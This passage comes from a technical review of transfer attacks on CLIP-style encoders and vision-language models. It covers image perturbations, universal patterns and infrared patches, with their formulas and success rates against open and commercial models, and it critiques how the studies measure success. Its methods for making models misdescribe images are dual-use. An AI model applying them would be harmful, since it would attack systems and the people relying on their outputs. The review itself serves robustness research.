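After each step, a small captioning model describes the altered image again, and the next step uses the new caption. The attack pulls $F$ towards the target's combined vector and away from the clean image's. The researchers used one CLIP encoder as the surrogate and a pixel limit of 8. They made no queries to the victims, which were two small captioning models (ViECap and SmallCap), UniDiffuser, and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. All values in the table are percentages, and "similarity" is the cosine with the target caption times 100.

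| Victim | Clean similarity | Image matching: similarity | "Target" | "Fool" | Chain of Attack: similarity | "Target" | "Fool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| SmallCap | 48.1 | 65.8 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 67.2 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| UniDiffuser | 40.2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 75.2 | 94.2 | 98.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 44.6 | 44.9 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 14.5 | 28.4 |
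| LLaVA-13B | 44.3 | 45.2 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 45.8 | 12.3 | 24.3 |

The two measures can rank attacks differently. On ViECap, text matching had a higher similarity than image matching (77.0) but a lower "target" rate (69.3%). On LLaVA-13B, Chain of Attack raised similarity by only 1.5 points, yet the judge classified almost a quarter of the answers as wrong.

The "target" rates probably overstate how often the victim described the target. The success rate is an average of the judge's scores, so a wrong answer that doesn't describe the target still adds half a point. If the "target" column follows this formula and "fool" counts every answer above zero, the share of full successes is twice the "target" rate minus the "fool" rate. For Chain of Attack, that gives 97.3% on ViECap, but 0.6% on LLaVA-7B and 0.3% on LLaVA-13B, so the attack would often have made LLaVA describe the wrong thing but almost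 never the target. The other attacks fit this reading too, since the "target" rate is between 50% and 60% of the "fool" rate in all ten tests on LLaVA.

Xie and colleagues report no judge scores for clean images. Their reference descriptions came from MiniGPT-4, and another model may describe the same clean photograph differently enough to earn half a point. Rates of a few percent on LLaVA could therefore reflect ordinary differences between the two models' descriptions.

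### One perturbation built on up to 64 encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, combined an ensemble with a universal perturbation. They optimised a single noise pattern, with a pixel limit of 12, on pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-style encoders. Computing gradients on the whole pool at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only the few encoders with the highest value of

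$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}} .$$

$R_i$ is a running average of how well encoder $i$ still resists the pattern, $n_i$ counts how often the attack has chosen it, and $n$ counts all choices so far. The first term favours encoders that are hard to fool, and the second favours those the attack has rarely chosen.

The researchers measured success as the relative fall in a task's score. If accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, the success rate is 75%. The table gives the average success rate for nine victim encoders on eight image collections, then the fall in caption quality for four generative VLMs on COCO, measured with CIDEr, which scores overlap with human-written captions.

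| Surrogates | Classification | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 34.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 52.9 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 53.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 64.1 |

The best earlier universal perturbation reached 51.6% on classification, so a large pool of surrogates helps. But on VizWiz, a collection of questions about images, the effect on MiniGPT-4 fell from 6.5% with 16 surrogates to 4.0% with 64.

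Huang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the pool of 16 encoders contributed more to this success than their scoring formula, which they call the main driver. Choosing encoders at random from the pool gave 66.9% on classification, 18.5 points more than using one surrogate. Choosing them by the formula added another 2.3 points.

None of the nine victim encoders was in the pool. Four of them come from outside OpenAI, and for each of these the largest pool contains another encoder trained on the same dataset. The other five are OpenAI encoders, whose training data no pool member used, so they are the better test of transfer to an unfamiliar model.

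The researchers also built universal patches, which can change pixels by any amount but incur a penalty for size. Success on classification was 49.9% with 16 encoders, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. However, the penalty was three times weaker for the pool of 64 than for the pool of 16, so the jump may come largely from a bigger patch.

For targeted perturbations, they wrote or borrowed ten target sentences and added each one to the list of labels. With the three pools, the target ranked first on 75.8%, 79.7% and 80.4% of images. The rate ranged from 54.5% on photographs of cars to 100% on CIFAR-10 with the largest pool.

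The effect on captions was less precise. On LLaVA, the targeted perturbations from the largest pool lowered CIDEr by 45.9%, but the captions scored only 14.2 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences they share with the target sentence. The researchers say the responses closely match the target, but 14.2 is weak support for that, even though BLEU-4 gives low scores to good paraphrases. They also report no score for clean captions to compare it with.

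The targeted perturbations were also effective at causing errors in general. They lowered CIDEr more than the untargeted one on OpenFlamingo (70.7% against 53.3%), LLaVA (45.9% against 29.6%) and MiniGPT-4 (40.2% against 28.6%), but less on BLIP-2 (52.2% against 64.1%).

### Fainter changes, and one changed word

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, presented RAO, an untargeted attack that has a pixel limit of only 2 and also replaces one word of the accompanying text. The main test is retrieval, in which a model finds the right caption for a photograph or vice versa. An attack succeeds if the right match no longer ranks first.

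Ordinary gradient descent follows only the latest gradient. RAO keeps the earlier ones too and mixes them with random weights:

$$\hat g=\sum_{q=1}^{k}\mu_q\,g_q,\qquad \sum_{q=1}^{k}\mu_q=1 ,$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient from step $q$. It tries ten such directions per step, discards those that do no better than the clean image, and combines the updates from the rest. The clean image is an easy standard to beat after the first few steps, so this filter probably removes little later on.

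With a single surrogate model, RAO's average success rate against three other models was 56.2% using one CLIP encoder, 47.5% using another, 71.1% using ALBEF and 68.5% using TCL. Like CLIP, ALBEF and TCL are trained to match images with text. RAO beat the strongest earlier attack by 5 to 8 percentage points in each case.

Attacks built on ALBEF made CLIP choose the wrong caption for 62.3% of photographs, while attacks built on CLIP made ALBEF do so for only 32.0%. A single pair of models therefore can't show how well a method transfers in general.

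An attacker who controls only the camera image should expect results far below these averages. Shen and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the victim.

| Change | Wrong caption for a photograph | Wrong photograph for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and one word | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| One word only | 20.1% | 40.4% |
| Picture only | 13.9% | 18.7% |
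| Picture only, without mixed gradients | 11.6% | 16.6% |
| Picture only, without mixed gradients or random transformations | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Replacing one word did more damage than altering the image. Among the image techniques, random cropping, shifting, resizing and noise added 6 to 7 points, while the mixed gradients RAO is named after added about 2.

The researchers also gave a BLIP captioning model adversarial images made with ALBEF as the substitute model. BLIP's CIDEr score fell 21%, from 133.0 to 104.6. SADCA, an earlier attack, reduced it to almost the same level, 104.3.

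### Tests on commercial models

Most of these attacks are meant to replace the meaning of the whole image. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is instead meant to change how a model identifies one object, for example so that it mistakes a dog for a cat but describes everything else correctly.

In a Vision Transformer, each patch of the image gathers information from the others, so its final vector also describes the surrounding scene. V-Attack works on the "value" vectors in the last attention block, which represent what each patch contributes before this mixing. It first finds the set $A$ of patches whose value vectors resemble the source text "dog", then maximises

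$$\sum_{i\in A}\big[s_i(\text{cat})-s_i(\text{dog})\big] ,$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine between patch $i$'s value vector and a text. Without the first step, the score for questions put to DeepSeek-VL, an open VLM, fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

The test used 300 COCO photographs, and the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16. GPT-4o judged the outputs and gave 1 point for the intended replacement, 0.5 for a partial change and 0 for none. Attacks built on three surrogates scored 0.536 for captions from the open VLM InternVL, 0.560 for DeepSeek-VL and 0.668 for GPT-4o. With a single surrogate, the scores were 0.283, 0.210 and 0.445, respectively.

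LLaVA was the exception, with 0.554 for the single surrogate and 0.504 for the ensemble. The single surrogate was LLaVA's own image encoder, so knowing the victim's encoder helped the attack more than using an ensemble did.

Nie and colleagues then tried the same photographs on commercial models that were current in 2025. This report uses the model names from their paper, which doesn't give exact versions for all of them.

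| Model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.597 |
| o3 | 0.589 | 0.378 |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 |
| Gemini 2.5 with thinking | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 |

The half points make these scores hard to read as success rates. A score of 0.534 on GPT-5 could mean that 53% of captions named the new object and the rest were unaffected, or that 7% named it and 93% changed partially. Ordinary captioning errors are unlikely to explain the scores, because the weakest attack in the same study scored only about 0.03 on GPT-4o. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these results don't show how those models would respond.

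*VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines several reference images with principal component analysis, which UCGP also uses. It pulls the altered image towards pictures of the target and away from pictures of the original, but compares them only along the few directions in which their vectors vary most. These directions are similar across encoders. For eight surrogates, the ten main directions had an average overlap of 0.60 (1 means identical), compared with 0.01 for random directions. A change that moves the image along these directions in one encoder therefore has a fair chance of moving it similarly in another.

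With eight surrogates, VCP-Attack succeeded on an average of 94.2% of images across seven open VLMs, and 75.3% across GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Here an open language model classified each caption as closer to the original or the target. It did this twice, with the options swapped, and an attack counted only if it picked the target both times. Swapping the options removes a bias towards the first one, but the rule is still lenient, because if the original is a zebra and the target a cockatoo, a caption about almost any bird would probably count.

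The scoring rule may explain much of the disagreement between studies. The 2025 paper on M-Attack, which uses random crops and an ensemble, claims in its title a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the V-Attack study, which asked for a single object to change, M-Attack scored 0.544 for captions from GPT-4o. In the VCP-Attack study, it averaged 71.9% on the open models and 55.8% on the three commercial ones. The studies also attacked different sets of models, but the first two results both include GPT-4o, so a difference in the named model can't explain the gap there.

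For open-ended questions, the attacker also needs a wrong answer that fits the question. In *Omni-Attack* (2026), a language model writes a plausible but incorrect answer to serve as the target. For questions about text in an image, a judge uses a second prompt to decide whether the victim's reading matches the reference text. The *Omni-Attack* benchmark has 1,000 items covering both general questions and text reading.

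Studies also disagree about whether larger models are safer. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie and colleagues concluded that they are, because both versions of LLaVA resisted attacks that fooled smaller captioning models. But VCP-Attack showed no such trend, succeeding on 93.4%, 90.2% and 95.0% of images for versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. LLaVA may have resisted because its encoder differed from the single, smaller surrogate that Xie and colleagues used. V-Attack used LLaVA's own encoder and scored highly, which supports this explanation, although it could also change pixels by twice as much and had an easier goal.

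## Experiments with substitute models on infrared images

Two attacks from July 2026 use gradients from surrogate models on infrared images. InfraQR adds a small patch at the edge of each image, and AirflowAttack covers every image with the same faint pattern. Of the two studies, only AirflowAttack's tests whether an attack built on one encoder works against another. The fullest test of such transfer is in the study of UCGP, the reusable curved-grid patch.

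### A patch at the edge of the image

Li and colleagues asked whether a patch could change the label without covering the object. Their program places a plain grey square at each of 16 positions along the image's border, finds the position where the cosine for the true label falls most, and puts InfraQR's patch there.

The three fixed corner markers take up 147 of the 441 cells in the patch's grid, which leaves 294 for the program to set. Each of these has a hidden number $z_i$, which a steep S-shaped function turns into a brightness $v_i$ between 0 and 1. The brightness changes smoothly with $z_i$, so the surrogate's gradients can guide all 294 cells at once. The program minimises

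$$\max\Big(0,\;S_y-\max_{k\neq y}S_k\Big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{294}\sum_{i}v_i(1-v_i) .$$

The first term is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The second term is largest when the cells are mid-grey and zero when every cell is either black or white, so it pushes the cells towards black or white. The weight $\lambda$ keeps this effect weak.

The program stops as soon as any wrong label scores highest. A finished image may therefore only barely fool its surrogate, and another encoder with slightly different cosine similarities could easily rank the correct label first again. QR-STT and CFGPatch instead include a margin in their losses that favours a clear gap between the wrong label's score and the correct one's.

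The test used 300 infrared images in 30 categories. The counts in the table and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Encoder | Right before the attack | Fooled by InfraQR | Success rate | Published accuracy after the attack | Accuracy implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 296 | 290 | 97.97% | 0.70% | 2.0% |
| OpenCLIP | 288 | 266 | 92.36% | 3.64% | 7.3% |
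| Meta-CLIP | 290 | 249 | 85.86% | 10.81% | 13.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 295 | 106 | 35.93% | 62.40% | 63.0% |

The published accuracies are slightly too low. Li and colleagues appear to have subtracted the attack's success rate from the accuracy over all 300 images, but the success rate counts only images the encoder classified correctly before the attack. An accuracy of 0.70% would mean 2.1 correct images, which is impossible. The actual number is probably six, so the attack still almost always works on OpenAI CLIP.

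However, these are white-box results, because Li and colleagues attacked each encoder with that encoder's own gradients. They call the encoders surrogates because they later tried the same images on captioning models. The fall from 98.67% to 0.70% therefore shows what an attacker with OpenAI CLIP's weights can do, but doesn't measure how well the patch would work on an unfamiliar encoder. Against EVA-CLIP, the attack failed on almost two thirds of images even though the attacker had the model's weights.

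The claim that the patch works without covering the object may not hold for every image. If part of the object reaches the border, the grey square will tend to be placed there, because covering that part lowers the image's cosine similarity to the true label. As a partial check, three other patterns in the same positions (HCB, AdvIC and AdvGrid) changed the label on 1.7% to 11.8% of images on OpenAI CLIP, and on at most 15.6% on any encoder, so covering the chosen spot is rarely enough to change the label. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the QR-like layout, because the patterns also differ in how they are optimised and how many adjustable values they have.

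LoSA, a later attack, recolours the inside of a logo so that a visible and an infrared model both give one chosen wrong label. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a "cross-architecture" test in which LoSA succeeded on 65% of image pairs with OpenCLIP, 46% with Meta-CLIP and 59% with EVA-CLIP. They ran a new search on each encoder, using that encoder's scores, so the test shows that the method works on several encoders but not whether a finished logo transfers from one to another.

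### One pattern for every aerial image

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AirflowAttack*, attacked models that interpret infrared aerial and satellite images. They built a single pattern that resembles turbulent warm air and added it to every image. Their surrogate was a small OpenAI CLIP encoder that they had trained further on about 48,600 infrared-style images with captions. The pattern is

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\tanh(aP+rR)\,G ,$$

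where $P$ is a fixed picture of airflow, $R$ is a smooth adjustment and $G$ fades the result where the airflow is weak. The constant $r$ sets the weight of the adjustment, and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel can move. The surrogate's gradients set only $R$ and the strength $a$. $R$ comes from a 32 by 32 grid, which makes 1,025 values in total. (The paper gives 325, which would fit an 18 by 18 grid.)

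Minimising the loss in the paper's main text would strengthen the correct match, which is the opposite of the attack's aim. It is the contrastive loss that developers minimise when they train a CLIP-style encoder. In the example of the infrared person, this loss rises from 0.05 to 1.11 when the probability of "person" falls from 95% to 33%, so minimising it would favour the clean image.

The appendix gives a different loss, which does suit an attack:

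$$\mathcal L=\frac{\text{probability of the clean image's top label after the change}}{\text{probability of that label before the change}} .$$

In the same example, this ratio falls from 1 to 0.35. According to the appendix, the experiments used this ratio as the loss, and the results fit that description, so the formula in the main text is probably a mistake. The main text and appendix also give different learning rates and weights for the term that keeps the pattern close to the airflow picture. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the original code to know which settings produced the results.

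Su and colleagues tested the pattern on 9,720 images and five encoders, all adapted to infrared. RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP are versions of CLIP trained on aerial and satellite images. For comparison, they also applied four simple, unoptimised disturbances. The table gives the percentage of images whose top label changed, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Disturbance | OpenAI CLIP B/32 (surrogate) | OpenCLIP B/32 | RemoteCLIP B/32 | GeoRSCLIP B/32 | OpenAI CLIP L/14 | Mean of five | Mean without surrogate |
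|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirflowAttack | 54.2 | 47.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 38.3 | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Stripes | 39.5 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Turbulence | 35.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| Hot and cold blocks | 29.6 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 29.1 |
| Sensor drift | 32.1 | 25.9 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 24.9 | 27.7 | 26.6 |

An attack counts as a success here if it changes the label, even if the original label was wrong or the new one is right. These success rates are therefore not comparable with InfraQR's, which count only images that the encoder classified correctly before the attack.

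The results are good evidence that AirflowAttack transfers between encoders with the same design and different training data, but much weaker evidence that it transfers between designs. AirflowAttack loses little when the surrogate is left out of the average, but three of the four other encoders share the surrogate's B/32 design. On the only encoder with a different design, OpenAI CLIP L/14, AirflowAttack beat simple turbulence by just 1.4 points.

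Most of the effect also seems to come from the airflow picture rather than the surrogate. On 416 separate images, the full attack changed the surrogate's label 47.9% of the time, while two versions driven mainly by the airflow picture did so 39.5% and 38.5% of the time. Optimising against the surrogate therefore added about nine percentage points. Su and colleagues did not run the weaker versions on the other encoders, so it is unclear how much of that gain transfers.

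The pattern's success depended heavily on the scene. In a smaller test on the surrogate, it changed the label of all nine desert images and all six cloud images, but only two of 19 images of dense housing. The researchers suggest that repeated roofs and blocks give the model strong outlines to rely on, whereas a desert is mostly texture. The counts are small but consistent with that explanation.

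### A large pixel limit and a loose measure of success

AirflowAttack's limit of 100 lets any pixel's brightness change by up to 39% of the full range. *GeoThreat* (2026), another attack on models for aerial images, uses a limit of 16, and the visible-light attacks described earlier use limits from 2 to 16.

AirflowAttack's pattern is less visible than its limit alone suggests. In the main run, pixels changed by only 3.4 on average and the most altered one changed by 87.6, so the pattern is faint over most of the image and strong in a few places. A conventional attack with a limit of 8 can change nearly every pixel by close to 8, more than twice AirflowAttack's average.

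AirflowAttack changed the label on an average of only 12.9% of images across the five encoders with a limit of 20, 42.2% with a limit of 100 and 59.7% with a limit of 200. The 42.2% is lower than the main result of 48.5% because this test used the smaller set of 416 images. A limit of 20 shrinks the whole pattern to about a fifth of its usual strength, so other attacks with the same limit may not be as weak. Su and colleagues report no results for the simple disturbances at lower limits, so it isn't known whether AirflowAttack keeps its lead there.

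The paper's highest figures come from another test, in which each encoder picked the closest of 1,000 captions for an image. The pattern changed the chosen caption for 94.4% to 98.8% of images, depending on the encoder. This is a much looser measure than a change of label, because many captions describe similar scenes. An image can move from one description of a harbour to another without changing scene category. The first caption may also have been wrong before the attack.

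The caption test also has no results for stripes, turbulence or the other simple disturbances, so it is unclear whether they would change as many captions as AirflowAttack, which changed 95%.

The pattern did disturb the image vectors, however. The average cosine with the correct caption fell by between 0.077 and 0.223, which is large compared with the usual gaps between labels. The fall was largest on OpenAI CLIP L/14, the encoder whose captions and labels changed least often. A large fall can leave the caption or label unchanged if the cosines for competing captions fall by a similar amount.

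### Tests on six generative models

Su and colleagues added the same pattern to the images shown to six generative VLMs. Two of them, GeoChat and H2RSVLM, are designed for aerial images, and the other four are general models. The first task was to name the scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its bottom row is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Clean | AirflowAttack | Turbulence | Stripes |
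|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.24 | 21.83 | 21.59 | 20.85 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.66 | 14.63 | 16.59 | 17.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.46 | 16.22 | 14.39 | 16.71 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.54 | 16.22 | 16.71 | 18.78 |
| GeoChat | 24.27 | 19.39 | 19.76 | 20.73 |
| H2RSVLM | 24.27 | 20.37 | 18.78 | 21.59 |
| Mean | 25.41 | 18.11 | 17.97 | 19.37 |

AirflowAttack clearly lowered accuracy, but simple turbulence lowered it just as much. AirflowAttack had outperformed turbulence on the CLIP encoders, but it did not do so here. These results are therefore evidence that the models handle disturbed images badly, not that an attack built on the surrogate transfers to them. The models also named fewer than 36% of the clean scenes correctly, which limited how far their accuracy could fall.

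The researchers compared each model's clean and attacked accuracy, with a strict correction for 18 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant for Qwen2.5-VL, InstructBLIP and both versions of LLaVA. The calculation is based on 1,000 images, but every percentage in the table for individual models corresponds to a whole number of images out of 820. With 820 images, the fall in accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 would not be significant under the same test. A test that paired each image's clean and attacked answers might still detect it.

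On other tasks the effects were smaller or harder to interpret. In object naming, no model's drop remained statistically significant after the strict correction. For captioning, Su and colleagues measured how much wording each caption shared with a reference, but published no score for clean images. For each model, the captions produced under AirflowAttack and the four simple disturbances scored within 0.4 points of one another on a 100-point scale. These results therefore can't show whether the attack damaged the captions, or by how much.

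In the last task, the models had to identify the infrared features visible in the image. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose under attack from 86.59% to 94.43%, and InstructBLIP's from 81.13% to 82.94%. The other four models' scores fell by one to four points. Su and colleagues conclude that the first two models became more confident because they mistook the pattern for real thermal evidence, such as temperature gradients.

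That explanation is possible, but the scores don't establish it. The simple disturbances raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to between 93.90% and 94.07% and raised InstructBLIP's by more than AirflowAttack did, so scores can rise without a pattern that resembles warm air. The question also lists the features to mention, including high contrast, bright structures and dark regions, so a model can score well by repeating the list. The score measures how well an answer matches the expected features, not the model's confidence. Showing a rise in confidence would require the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

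Su and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge how much Qwen2.5-VL's answers got worse. AirflowAttack scored 18.0, compared with 30.1 for turbulence, 23.2 for hot and cold blocks and 21.4 for stripes. AirflowAttack came first only after the researchers divided each score by the average change in the image, which was 1.7% of the brightness range for AirflowAttack and 4.2% for turbulence. AirflowAttack therefore does more damage per unit of change, but it might not do more damage than turbulence if turbulence were made equally faint.

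### Moving a finished patch to another encoder

Hu, Dong and colleagues tested transfer between encoders more directly. They optimised UCGP on one encoder, the surrogate, and applied the finished patch unchanged to three others. The search uses no information from those three. They repeated this with images of people from five collections, which gives five patches for each surrogate. Each cell in the table shows the mean success rate in percent, calculated from the five published rates, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

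| Surrogate | Tested on OpenAI CLIP | Tested on OpenCLIP | Tested on Meta-CLIP | Tested on EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 98.2 (94.3–100) | 17.8 (7.8–33.3) | 34.0 (9.2–51.2) | 21.8 (8.0–44.4) |
| OpenCLIP | 24.9 (4.2–37.9) | 41.6 (18.1–61.7) | 17.8 (6.8–40.1) | 16.3 (4.1–33.1) |
| Meta-CLIP | 9.0 (3.3–12.0) | 8.5 (5.7–11.6) | 46.7 (32.6–82.7) | 7.8 (1.6–12.3) |
| EVA-CLIP | 16.8 (7.5–46.6) | 12.1 (5.7–21.1) | 22.2 (8.2–51.3) | 55.5 (26.7–80.5) |

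On average, a patch succeeded on 60% of images when tested on the surrogate it was built on, and on 17% when tested on another encoder. Hu, Dong and colleagues report higher averages because they include the surrogate's own result. For patches built on OpenAI CLIP, excluding that result lowers the range of averages from 31–51% to 8–35%.

In the earlier tests on COCO images, a grid with random connections fooled the four encoders on 2.0% to 5.3% of images. Most of the rates here are well above that, so some attacks clearly transfer. The weakest pairs, however, do no better than the random grid. Four of the 60 transfer results are below 5%, and the lowest is 1.63%, for a Meta-CLIP patch tested on EVA-CLIP.

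UCGP loses far more effectiveness than AirflowAttack when transferred to another encoder, probably in part because it depends heavily on its search, whereas much of AirflowAttack's effect comes from a general disturbance that needs no surrogate. AirflowAttack also covers the whole image, and its evaluation counts any change of label as a success. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but UCGP's results are a better guide to what happens when an attacker builds a small patch using an encoder that differs from the target's.

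The matrix also casts doubt on Hu, Dong and colleagues' view that Meta-CLIP is the most robust encoder, which they base on UCGP's low success rate of 34.33% on COCO images. The COCO patch built on OpenAI CLIP fooled Meta-CLIP on 51.15% of images, more than the patch built on Meta-CLIP itself. The two rates may come from different selections of images, since 51.15% of 300 isn't a whole number, but the gap is large.

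Tests of patches moved between image collections support the same conclusion. The next table gives success rates, in percent, for patches optimised on the collection used for the test and for patches optimised on LSOTB-TIR, a set of thermal tracking videos. In each row, both patches were built for the encoder under attack.

| Test images | Meta-CLIP, patch from the same collection | Meta-CLIP, patch from LSOTB-TIR | EVA-CLIP, patch from the same collection | EVA-CLIP, patch from LSOTB-TIR |
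|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, infrared-style | 34.33 | 70.21 | 48.33 | 45.00 |
| LLVIP | 43.87 | 84.33 | 50.69 | 82.08 |
| M3FD | 32.60 | 18.64 | 26.67 | 65.38 |
| FLIR | 40.00 | 30.00 | 71.43 | 50.00 |

The COCO search on Meta-CLIP probably settled on a weak pattern, since a patch from different images did twice as well. The 34.33% therefore partly reflects how well the search worked, not just how robust the encoder is. The patch from LSOTB-TIR did better in half of the eight comparisons, sometimes by more than 30 points. The FLIR rates probably come from few images. Comparing the encoders' robustness would require running several searches on each one and testing the strongest patch from each encoder on the same new images.

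## Whether attacks built for classification carry over to captions and answers

If a pattern makes CLIP mistake a person for a dog, a captioning model with the same image encoder may also describe a dog. Chen and colleagues tested this with QR-STT, and the studies of CFGPatch, UCGP, InfraQR and the wrinkle attack include similar tests.

The studies measure only CLIP's label and the generated text, not the features that pass between them, so they can't show at which stage a transfer failed.

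### Three ways a text can change

Suppose a model describes a clean image as "a person standing beside a road" and the attacker wants "dog". After the attack, the model might write one of these captions:

- "Someone waiting near a street" has new wording but the same meaning.
- "A bright shape beside a road" has lost the person without gaining a dog.
- "A dog beside a road" gives the attacker the chosen target.

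The model could also write "a person with a dog", which includes both the target and the true object. Counting lost objects therefore doesn't measure how often the target appeared.

The infrared studies mostly measure lost or changed meaning. Chen and colleagues report a source-preservation rate, the share of outputs that GPT-5 judged to keep the meaning of the clean image, so a lower rate means more damage. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each caption with the one the same model wrote for the clean image. Clean captions therefore score 100, and even a harmless rewording may lower the score. For UCGP, CFGPatch and the wrinkle attack, a judge scored the clean and attacked outputs separately, and the researchers report how far the score fell.

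### Tests on visible-light images

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested whether public CLIP encoders are enough to attack models built for other tasks. Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), uses no labels or captions. It looks for a faint change to the image that minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\cos\big(f_l^p(x),\,f_l^p(x')\big) ,$$

where $f_l^p$ is the vector for image patch $p$ in layer $l$ of the encoder. Lowering this sum turns every patch vector away from its clean direction, in every layer. A classification attack needs to change only the final summary vector.

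The pixel limit was 8, and the attacker could not query the victims. The surrogates were two CLIP encoders, a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L). No captioning victim used either encoder. For comparison, the researchers attacked SAN, a model that labels every pixel of an image, by raising its training loss. The caption scores below are CIDEr, and the answer scores are percentages of correct answers.

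| Victim and task | Clean | Attack on SAN's labels | PRM, ViT-B/16 | PRM, ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapDec, captions | 92.4 | 82.3 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 87.3 | 64.5 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA, captions | 106.9 | 100.7 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, answers | 31.9 | 26.7 | 20.8 | 26.6 |
| LLaVA, answers | 54.1 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

With the ViT surrogate, PRM cut LLaVA's caption score by 47%, while the attack on SAN's labels cut it by 6%. An attack built on a public encoder can therefore damage a captioning model's output, but an attack aimed only at one task's output may transfer poorly to other tasks. QR-STT, CFGPatch and InfraQR all target labels, so in this respect they are more like the attack on SAN than like PRM. PRM also worked better when it disturbed all layers than when it disturbed only the last one.

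The attacks degraded answers less than captions. With the ViT surrogate, the two models kept an average of 67% of their clean question-answering accuracy. Hu, Gu and colleagues suggest that question-answering models have learned to guess from the wording of the question. Asking the same questions without an image would show how many of the remaining correct answers depend on the picture.

In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues attacked models made by retraining all the weights of a public model for a new task. The attacker knows the public weights but not the retrained ones. The attacker alters the image to push the public model's internal vectors away from their clean directions, including vectors in layers that combine image and text, and then queries the victim model. If the altered image doesn't change the prediction, the attacker replaces words in the text with synonyms. If that also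 fails, the attacker alternates between changing the image and the words.

VLATTACK had higher success rates than the attacks it was compared with on all six tasks, including captioning and question answering. But its overall success rate counts attacks that changed the question or needed feedback from the victim model, so it is a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve by altering only a thermal image.

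Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. They had the full weights of OpenFlamingo and optimised each image so that the model would answer "unknown", with a pixel limit of 16. They then gave the model other prompts and counted a success only if the output matched the target text exactly. Their own method, CroPA, solves

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\delta_t}\ \mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta,\;q+\delta_t),\,T\big) ,$$

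where $q$ is the prompt, $T$ the target text and $\mathcal L$ the loss for producing it. While the image change $\delta$ makes the target more likely, the prompt change $\delta_t$ makes it less likely, which forces the image to work under difficult prompts. The attacker uses $\delta_t$ only while building the image. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Prompts used to build the image | General questions | Questions about the image | Classification | Captioning |
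|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 39 | 21 | 5 |
| Ten | 67 | 86 | 64 | 31 |
| Ten, with CroPA | 92 | 98 | 70 | 34 |

With one prompt, the target text appeared as the caption for only 5% of images, even though the attacker had the victim's weights. Across six target texts, the caption rate ranged from 0% to 34% with one prompt and from 17% to 72% with CroPA. Exact matching is strict, since it would count "the answer is unknown" as a failure, but the gap between tasks is still large.

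The images rarely worked on other models. The success rate was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs but used different language models in this test. It was near zero between models with very different architectures. Making an unfamiliar model produce a chosen text thus seems much harder than damaging its description of an image. The judge scores that Xie and colleagues reported for LLaVA also suggest this, since many descriptions were wrong but hardly any described the target.

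### Results for captions

The next table gives the caption results for the infrared attacks and for the wrinkle attack, which Hu, Sun and colleagues tested on visible-light photographs. The QR-STT column shows the source-preservation rate in percent, so lower numbers mean more damage. The other columns show how far the judge's score fell on a 100-point scale, with larger drops meaning more damage. The judges and scoring rules differ, so the columns can't be used to rank the attacks.

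| Model (image encoder) | QR-STT, meaning kept | CFGPatch, visible | CFGPatch, infrared | UCGP | InfraQR | Wrinkles, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (OpenAI CLIP) | 51.72 | 13.14 | 15.15 | 17.24 | 23.04 | 24.09 |
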